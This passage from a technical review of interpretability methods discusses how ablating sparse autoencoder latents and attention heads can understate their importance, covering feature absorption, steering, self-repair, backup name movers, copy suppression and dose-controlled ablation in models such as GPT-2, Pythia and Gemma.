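The ablation removes only $z_j (d_j \cdot u)$. Suppose the total along $u$ is 10, with 6 from the ablated latent, 3 from other latents and 1 from the error. The ablation leaves 4. If 3 is enough to activate a later neuron, the output may hardly change.

### Splitting and absorption

A large SAE often has several latents where a smaller one has only one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model may use the general category. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a real case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They detect such splits by training a classifier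 on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent makes the classifier much better, the feature is probably split.

This kind of splitting explains fewer null results than one might expect. In the formal model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the smaller latents all write the same direction, but only one is active on any given input. Ablating that latent therefore removes the original latent's whole contribution on that input. The effect looks small only when it is averaged over inputs on which the other latents are active. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) assumes two to three latents per feature, a rough figure based on measurements of other SAEs. With 2.5 equally common latents, ablating one would still produce 40% of the average effect of ablating them all.

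Absorption can make an ablation have no effect at all. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and studied a layer 3 latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". The latent was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", which the model could spell. Because the latent's activation $z_j$ is already zero on "short", ablating it changes nothing there, even though the model does use the feature.

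A latent for the word "short" was supplying the "starts with S" information in place of the main latent. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with a "starts with S" probe as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), ablating the "short" latent lowered the right letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. To check which part of the latent mattered, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from it and ablated the rest, and the effect disappeared.

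SAE training encourages absorption because it penalises having many latents active. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent and use one latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general feature. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, though the ablations on "short" concern only one latent in one SAE. *SAEBench* (2025) also describes partial absorption, in which the main latent is still weakly active and other latents supply the rest of the feature.

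### The part the SAE doesn't rebuild

Subtracting $z_j d_j$ leaves the SAE's error $\varepsilon$ in place, along with any part of the feature that $\varepsilon$ contains. The alternative is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out both the latent and $\varepsilon$. Comparing that run with the original model would mix the effect of removing the latent with the effect of removing the error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without.

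Their comparison isolates the latent, but in a model that is already missing $\varepsilon$. It is worth running the ablation both ways. If the latent matters only when $\varepsilon$ is absent, the error may contain enough of the feature to replace it. (Attribution graphs, which a later section covers, show this error as separate nodes.)

Single ablations may be uninformative even when an SAE's reconstruction error is small. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B. Reconstruction quality was almost unrelated to how well the effects of individual latents explained their combined effect.

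### The name latents in GPT-2 small

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran a series of latent ablations on the Mary and John task. He trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of 2,000 prompts. For each of the 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

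Ablating one of the ten most selective latents lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on prompts where its preferred name was the answer. On other prompts it had almost no effect. Munigety then ablated several latents at once and measured the result over all names:

| Latents ablated | Logit difference | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
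| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

He concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

The single ablations are good evidence that the latents contribute. The joint ablation is much weaker evidence of redundancy, because the ten most selective latents belong to ten different names. Removing the latents for Tom and Carol should have little effect on a prompt whose answer is Mary. If all 16 names are equally common and each latent affects only its own name, ablating ten should lower the average by $10/16 \times 0.67$, or about 0.42. It fell by 0.39, which is roughly what we would expect from the single ablations. The joint ablation doesn't show what happens when a prompt loses every latent that carries its answer.

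The accuracy is also unsurprising, because on a typical prompt the right name's lead falls by 0.67 from 3.71, which still leaves it about 21 times as probable as the wrong name.

The rest of the name information is more likely to be in other latents than in the reconstruction error. The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, although a feature that explains little variance can still matter. About 87 latents were active on each prompt, and the fifteen that Munigety ablated explained only 30.7% of the variance. When he tried names that the SAE had not seen in training, three latents outside the top ten responded most strongly, so the SAE also has more general name latents.

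The model can also recover the name from an earlier token. Munigety intervened only at the last token, which left the name intact where it first appears. One of the three name movers is in layer 10, after the ablation, and can still copy the name from that earlier token. To test for this, a researcher could ablate the name at its original position too, or check whether the name's direction reappears at the last token in later layers, which would mean the model has computed the feature again.

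The latents' effects also depended on how the prompts were worded. In a second measurement, the average effect was 0.89 on standard prompts and 0.42 after Munigety rephrased them, although the latents remained strongly active. The effect of the latent for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who tested only the rephrased prompts might have concluded that the model didn't use that latent. The study covers one small model and one small SAE trained on the task's own prompts, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

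### Removing a direction or a group of latents

If several latents or neurons write the same feature, the researcher can instead ablate its direction by subtracting $(h \cdot u)\,u$ from the whole activation. In the invented example above, this removes all 10 units of the feature instead of 6. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares the two kinds of ablation in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some units in the model's MLP layers compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating this unit changed the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.001 nats. Projecting the corresponding direction out of the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction. For a unit that responds to sentence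 boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions, because ablating units understates a feature's importance in a redundant network. His results support the general point, but the ratios are hard to interpret. If removing a random direction has almost no effect, an effect 148 times as large could still be small. A random direction in 768 dimensions also usually contains very little of the activation, so part of the difference may come from how much each projection removes. Random directions that contain as much of the activation as the feature's direction would be a stricter control.

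Projection can also remove too much, because it deletes everything along $u$, including any constant and the overlapping parts of other features. Removing the function-word direction did only 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, which suggests that the direction carries more than the distinction between function words and other words. But projecting a direction out of one layer's output doesn't affect copies that other layers write.

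One can also ablate a group of latents at once. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. For each of four tasks, they selected latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts, then ablated them all while keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents were active. The intact model got every test prompt right. Each cell below gives the number of latents, the accuracy without them, and the average accuracy without a random set.

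| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5: 95.7% / 98.3% | 5: 65.1% / 95.7% | 4: 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labelling by trigger words | 25: 76.5% / 93.4% | 9: 18.4% / 93.6% | 14: 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Applying made-up rules | 78: 71.3% / 94.4% | 22: 47.1% / 95.7% | 20: 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translating words | 27: 89.9% / 98.7% | 14: 72.9% / 98.2% | 16: 66.0% / 97.5% |

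The matched controls make it unlikely that the damage came only from removing very active latents. The experiment can't show which latents in a set mattered, or whether any was necessary by itself. Results also differed between SAEs, even though the model, layer and token position were the same throughout. On the trigger-word task, ablating 9 latents from one SAE left accuracy at 18.4%, while ablating 25 from another left it at 76.5%. A weak effect can therefore reflect how an SAE divides up the activation, or which latents the researcher selected.

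Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. Subtracting $z_j d_j$ always changes the activation along the same line, but the effects on the logits rarely pointed in a consistent direction. The effects of latents involved in copying or rule-following were especially scattered, probably because the right output differs from prompt to prompt. Measuring one fixed token, or averaging the logit changes over prompts, could miss the effect of such a latent.

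### Adding the feature instead

Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activation, can reveal an effect that ablation misses when the feature is also present elsewhere in the model. Danilov and colleagues prefer steering for this reason. In a preliminary check on Gemma-3-4B-IT, they found that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was linked to, though they give no numbers. They argue that other latents may carry the same feature, and that the model can also recover it from other tokens.

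They steer by adding $\alpha\, m_j d_j$ at every token, where $m_j$ is the latent's highest activation in their dataset and $\alpha$ is 2 or −2. Negative steering can cancel the contributions of other latents that write the same direction, which an ordinary ablation leaves in place. But it goes far beyond removal, because it pushes the latent's effective activation below zero, which never happens in a normal run.

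Steering can show that adding a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. The steered activation may also be unlike any in a normal run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Leaving the usual range is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, like the dormant directions Makelov and colleagues described.

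Using ordinary values reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions also differ from normal activations, so ablation experiments have the same problem. They propose an extra training objective that keeps learned interventions closer to normal activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that this objective reduces the overall difference without targeting the harmful part. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where normal ones lie instead of in a straight line.

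Danilov and colleagues counted a latent as having an effect if a language model judge found a consistent change in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups. As a control, they applied the same test to 50 random directions in each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of those directions passed. A change in the output alone is therefore poor evidence that a latent matters.

The kind of change is more informative. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% for the selected latents. A few of the latents made the model act more like its default assistant, but none of the random directions that passed did. At the same rate, we would expect about three such cases among the random directions that passed in layer 9 and fewer than one in each of the two later layers, so their absence is weak evidence in those later layers.

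If ablating a latent had no effect, a milder test is to add the latent on prompts where the feature is absent, at a strength it reaches on ordinary prompts. Adding it on prompts that already contain the feature could also have no effect, because later components may be saturated.

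## How much do later components make up for a removed one?

Even when an ablation removes a signal completely, later components can make up for part of the lost effect (self-repair). Some may contribute more to the right answer, and others may suppress it less.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking their circuit for missing parts. The circuit had several heads of most kinds, so they removed all three name movers to look for more. Removing them caused the surprisingly small drop of 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a somewhat larger change for the same three heads, 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or 11%.

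To find out what had replaced the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching with those heads still removed. New heads now had a direct effect on the logits, and the researchers called the eight strongest ones backup name movers. In the intact model, these eight heads had behaved in different ways:

- Four closely resembled name movers.
- Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both.
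- One attended more to the first "John" and copied it.
- One seemed to track the subjects of clauses, and so copied the second "John".

A search based on the logit difference would miss a head that copies both names equally. The name "backup" describes only what backup name movers do in this task. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that these heads sometimes move names in more general text, even when nothing has been removed.

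### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model and on a different task. Ablating a layer of their Chinchilla model usually had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. To find out why, they recorded every layer's contribution in an intact run, ablated one attention or MLP layer at the last token, and recorded the contributions again. They used replacement values from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the results varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

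In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Several late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

For each of the 1,209 factual prompts and each ablated layer $k$, they added up the changes in all later layers:

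$$C_k = \sum_{l \text{ after } k} (d'_l - d_l)$$

Here $d_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$ in the intact run and $d'_l$ is its direct effect after the ablation. They then fitted a line relating this compensation to the ablated layer's direct effect. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

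The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it recovered. If later layers always recovered exactly half of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance but have a slope of 0.5. For every attention layer after layer 13, the slope was below 1, so the compensation was incomplete.

Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Ablating the last layers had mainly direct effects, because few layers come after them. Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations, while MLP layers did almost all of it after ablations at layer 23.

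Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes self-repair. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it.

### Measuring the repair of one head

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

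$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with the output it gives on an unrelated text usually reduces the direct effect to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means later components and the final normalisation made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

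If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the formula gives −0.3. Later components perform worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. The formula measures only the net result, so repair and breakage can offset each other. If some later components gain 0.6 and others lose 0.3, self-repair is again 0.3.

The formula is also less useful for heads that affect the answer mainly through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. If ablating a head with no direct effect lowers the logit by 1, the formula gives −1, even if other components prevented a larger fall.

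Rushing and Nanda ablated every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, especially in later layers. Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, they compared models using only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The model usually made up for only part of the removed head's effect, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

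### Variation between tokens

Compensation on individual tokens can differ greatly from these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted the results for four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. For two of the heads, later components compensated on average, but the amount ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to more than it. When it was more, removing the head made the right token more likely.

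Another head, 20.14, had substantial direct effects, but their size was not clearly related to how much the logit changed after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair some heads almost completely. They conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

The variation also makes it hard to say what percentage of a head's effect the model repairs. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and later components happen to change by 0.3, the repair would be 3,000% of the direct effect, and a few such tokens could dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda therefore limited each token's percentage to between 0% and 100% when they estimated the contribution of normalisation.

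Some of the variation may come from the ablation itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different amount of the signal on different prompts. They controlled that amount in four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 supported the right answer almost linearly more as the researchers removed more of the signal, while 16 supported it less. The researchers had selected directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not apply to other components.

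### Repair and model size

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models repair themselves more or less than smaller ones. They ran the Mary and John task on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed heads that contribute directly to the right name.

The researchers removed enough heads from each model to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, scaling down the last head where necessary. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been an unfair comparison, because the ten strongest heads contributed about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. The table shows the results on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is the difference between the first two measurements, as a percentage of the contribution removed.

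| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, later components more than made up for the ablation, so the logit difference rose slightly. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss remained. Most of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so repair appears to drop in a step rather than decline steadily. Each size was trained only once, so the effect of size can't be separated from chance in training.

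Later components can still compensate in the larger models, despite the low figures. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding two groups of heads at their original outputs: the heads that had responded most helpfully, and two heads that suppress names the model is about to predict. In the 12B model, the logit difference then fell by 1.02 instead of 0.58.

The responses of these heads therefore prevented a loss of 0.44 logits, although net repair was only 0.27. Without these responses, the loss would have exceeded the 0.85 logits that the ablation removed directly, which suggests that the ablation also made other components perform worse. The helpful responses were spread across more heads in the larger model. One head accounted for at least 90% of the positive attention response in the 1B model, compared with 34 in the 12B model.

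Later components also compensate for heads that are damaged but not removed. Developers often quantise models, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of the selected heads to 4 bits and compared the fall in the logit difference with the loss of the heads' direct contribution. In Pythia, 55% of the loss reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share did not rise steadily with size. In Meta's OPT models, the share was 41% at 125 million parameters and 98% at 6.7 billion.

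Another result seems to show the opposite. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablating each model's five strongest induction heads, which help a model predict a sequence it has already seen. Depending on the model, the ablation removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement the model gained from repetition. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%), which the paper describes as the most extreme cases of compensation.

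But five heads are a much smaller share of GPT-2 large's 720 heads than of GPT-2 small's 144. Other heads may also have been doing the same work before the ablation, so the small loss could reflect duplication rather than self-repair. Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the direct loss, so their comparison is better evidence about the effect of model size, though only for one task.

Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover head 9.9 increased as the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They call this an initial investigation, and it covers only one head.

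Several of these studies are from 2026, but they tested older models. Gupta and colleagues also found repair in GPT-2 XL and in Llama 3.1 8B, which is from 2024, as are the four models Ahmad and colleagues tested. Results from GPT-2 may not carry over even to the 2024 models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in ordinary runs of Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not of GPT-2 or Phi. Removing a layer from one of the first five families may therefore also remove the need for the next layer's correction.

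### Does partial repair spoil circuit discovery?

Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit searches can often work despite self-repair, because the goal is to identify which components belong in the circuit, not to measure their exact effects, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2.0 and all others have effects below 0.05. If later components repair 70% of the loss, ablating the important head still lowers the logit by 0.6, and the search will find it easily. McGrath and colleagues likewise conclude that automated searches still have some signal to use, because compensation is typically incomplete.

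This argument is weaker for components of moderate importance. Suppose a search keeps any head whose ablation lowers the logit by at least 0.1. Head A has a direct effect of 0.4, but later components make up for 80% of it, so ablating A lowers the logit by only 0.08. Head B has a direct effect of 0.2, and later components make up for none of it. The search keeps B and discards A, although A contributes twice as much directly in the intact model.

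The argument fails when repair is complete or excessive. Rushing and Nanda warn that this may happen on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use. It does happen in the three smaller Pythia models. Someone who ablated the selected heads and looked only at the logit difference would conclude that the heads were useless or slightly harmful, even though they directly contributed about 0.8 logits to the right answer. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake with the name movers because they had measured direct effects before removing the heads.

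Self-repair can also cause a search to miss the backups. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their complete 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have had no reason to include the backups.

To test for completeness, they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, then compared the average logit differences $F$:

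$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of $K$. When $K$ is the name movers, the full model still performs well because it has backup heads, but the simpler circuit has nothing to replace the name movers. The 26-head circuit passed this test, both for the name movers and when the researchers removed random sets of heads or other whole classes.

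The circuit failed the test when Wang and colleagues used a greedy search for the most damaging sets of heads. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Even with the eight backup heads added, the circuit did not include everything that can support the behaviour when parts of it are missing.

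## Is the compensation a reaction to the damage or already present before it?

Later components can offset an ablation in two opposite ways, which McGrath and colleagues separate with a toy model. One component writes $x$, which normally equals some input $u$. A later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged if $f$ has either of these forms:

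$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\;\text{(backup)}$$

With erasure, $y$ is 0 before and after the ablation because the later component was already cancelling the first one. With a backup, $y$ is $u$ both times, but the first component supplies it in the intact model and the second does so after the ablation. An unchanged $y$ can therefore mean either that the ablated component had no net effect or that the model relied on it until another component replaced it.

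### Normalisation

Some compensation happens without any later component responding. The last normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this number falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output goes straight to the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right token's logit:

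$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here the logit is measured relative to the average logit over all tokens, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21 rather than 0.5.

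Ablation tends to shorten the stream because components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them predict the same token. Removing one component's output shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

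Zeroing a head in the last layer could shorten the stream by around 5%. In the example above, that would turn the expected fall of 0.5 into a rise of about 0.26. Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. No later component could have caused the rise, because the head was in the last layer of a model that runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel.

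Normalisation matters less for the logit difference because it scales both logits by the same factor. On the Mary and John task, where the average difference is 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage at 100%, so their estimate of around 30% could mean either that normalisation offsets about a third of the effect on most tokens, or that it offsets more than the whole effect on 30% of tokens and little on the others. Researchers can remove this kind of compensation by holding $S$ at its original value during the ablation.

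### Erasure by later neurons

Erasure can also be partial. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that depends on it adds $-0.7x$. Zeroing the first component also removes the $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the first component's direct effect was $x$. The other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair, even though no component has replaced the lost contribution.

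This requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If a third component drove both separately, the opposition would remain after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the top answer's logit less after an ablation. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On each of the tokens where that layer compensated most, they identified the neuron whose contribution had risen most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it lowered the logit less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so measuring only the entire layer would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution.

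A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the strongest neurons differ between prompts. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These few neurons do not account for all of the compensation in an MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that partly cancel, so adding up only the helpful changes can give more than 100% of the lost effect. Choosing the neuron with the largest rise on each token also favours neurons that started low, which may exaggerate how often that neuron had been opposing the answer.

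### A head that suppresses copied words

Attention heads can also oppose what earlier components write. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studies head 10.7 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small, which is one of the two negative name movers in the Mary and John circuit and behaves similarly in ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love" by copying the word from the context. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

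The weights support this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also gave the head queries that each represented the prediction of a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's highest attention score was for that same token.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They let the head read only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and let it do nothing except lower the logits of the tokens it read. They compared the resulting KL divergence from the intact model, $D_{\text{restricted}}$, with the divergence after they mean-ablated the head's direct effect, $D_{\text{ablated}}$:

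$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

Copy suppression therefore explains 76.9% of the head's impact by this measure. It doesn't explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly.

Head 10.7 reduces the model's average prediction error by making it less confident in copied words. Training could produce such a head for that reason alone, and self-repair would then be a side effect. If a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before layer 10, so the head has less to suppress.

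McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and added up the changes in all later components' contributions to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads had no large negative contributions to reduce, so they compensated differently.

Both responses depend on the name movers' output, which makes the negative heads attend more to the copied name and the backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. It is still unclear exactly what these heads read, because the direction that represents predicting the name had little effect on self-repair.

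Copy suppression also occurs in Llama 2, but the heads responsible are weaker in larger models. Their weakness might help explain why Gupta and colleagues found less repair in larger Pythia models, though neither study tested that connection.

### Do backups take over an unfinished task?

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation for backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the final prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the error. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and write a signal that the task is complete, so later heads would not copy it. If a researcher ablates the first head, the completion signal is missing, and a later head copies the name.

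They found some evidence for this in heads that reduce their own activity. They took a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the head again. One head in GPT-2 medium then had a smaller direct effect, and the reduction grew as they multiplied the added output by 1, 3 and 5. We would expect this if the output included a signal that the task was complete. But other heads became more active after receiving their own output, and some did both.

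In another test, they fed the backup name movers the same stream that the name movers read, skipping everything in between. The backup heads began to copy names, so they can evidently respond to the same input as the name movers, but something between the two groups normally prevents it. The attention results from McDougall and colleagues suggest that the name movers' own output is part of what prevents it.

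The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda report, without giving measurements, that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads belong to a multi-stage circuit that would be difficult to repeat in every layer. Some tasks may be too basic or too complicated for several layers to attempt in turn.

Iterative inference would also explain why models have backups at all, even though they never lose a component in ordinary use. Self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues found it in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random. Copy suppression also occurs in models trained without dropout. Dropout might still increase self-repair in models trained with it.

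McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components might sometimes break by accident during ordinary training, which would also reward robustness. They call this "natural dropout".

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that compensation comes from a fixed response that is already active in the intact model. To test this, they changed a component's signal by controlled amounts, which they call doses, because comparing an intact component with a removed one is not enough.

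In their true-or-false task, each statement had a partner of the opposite class that differed in a single fact. In each of the four models, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the present prompt, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

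$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the neuron the opposite class's activation. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so $m$ is 2.5:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1 | 1 |
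| Midpoint, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | 1.67 |

On the true statement, zeroing the neuron moves its activation past the value it has on the false statement, so it signals "false" even more strongly than it does there. On the false statement, zeroing strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. A researcher who averaged the two results could find little effect even though the neuron matters a great deal.

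Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of each class, but the dose for a single pair can be extreme. If the two activations are 4 and 3.6, replacing the first with a mean of 2.5 gives a dose of −6.5. In their data, such doses reached a size of 5.1. Resampling from balanced prompts of the same task is about equally likely to draw a replacement from either class. A same-class replacement gives a dose near 1 and removes almost nothing, while an opposite-class replacement gives a dose near −1.

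Doses outside the natural range also occur in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues put mean ablation of the name movers on the same scale and found that 40% of prompt pairs fell outside −1 to 1 for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

### A straight-line response

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction contributed to the right answer. They replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, from a run with the matching dose, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

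$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes when the core carries no class signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it supports the right answer more (or opposes it less) as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in Mistral-7B has $\text{own}_r = -0.39$ and $\gamma_r = -0.40$, so it contributes −0.79 in the intact model and −0.39 at a dose of 0. Removing the core's signal therefore produces an apparent repair of 0.40, even though the neuron still lowers the right answer's lead.

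The 52 counterweights and the 16 directions with positive slopes make up 68 of the 81 directions tested. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

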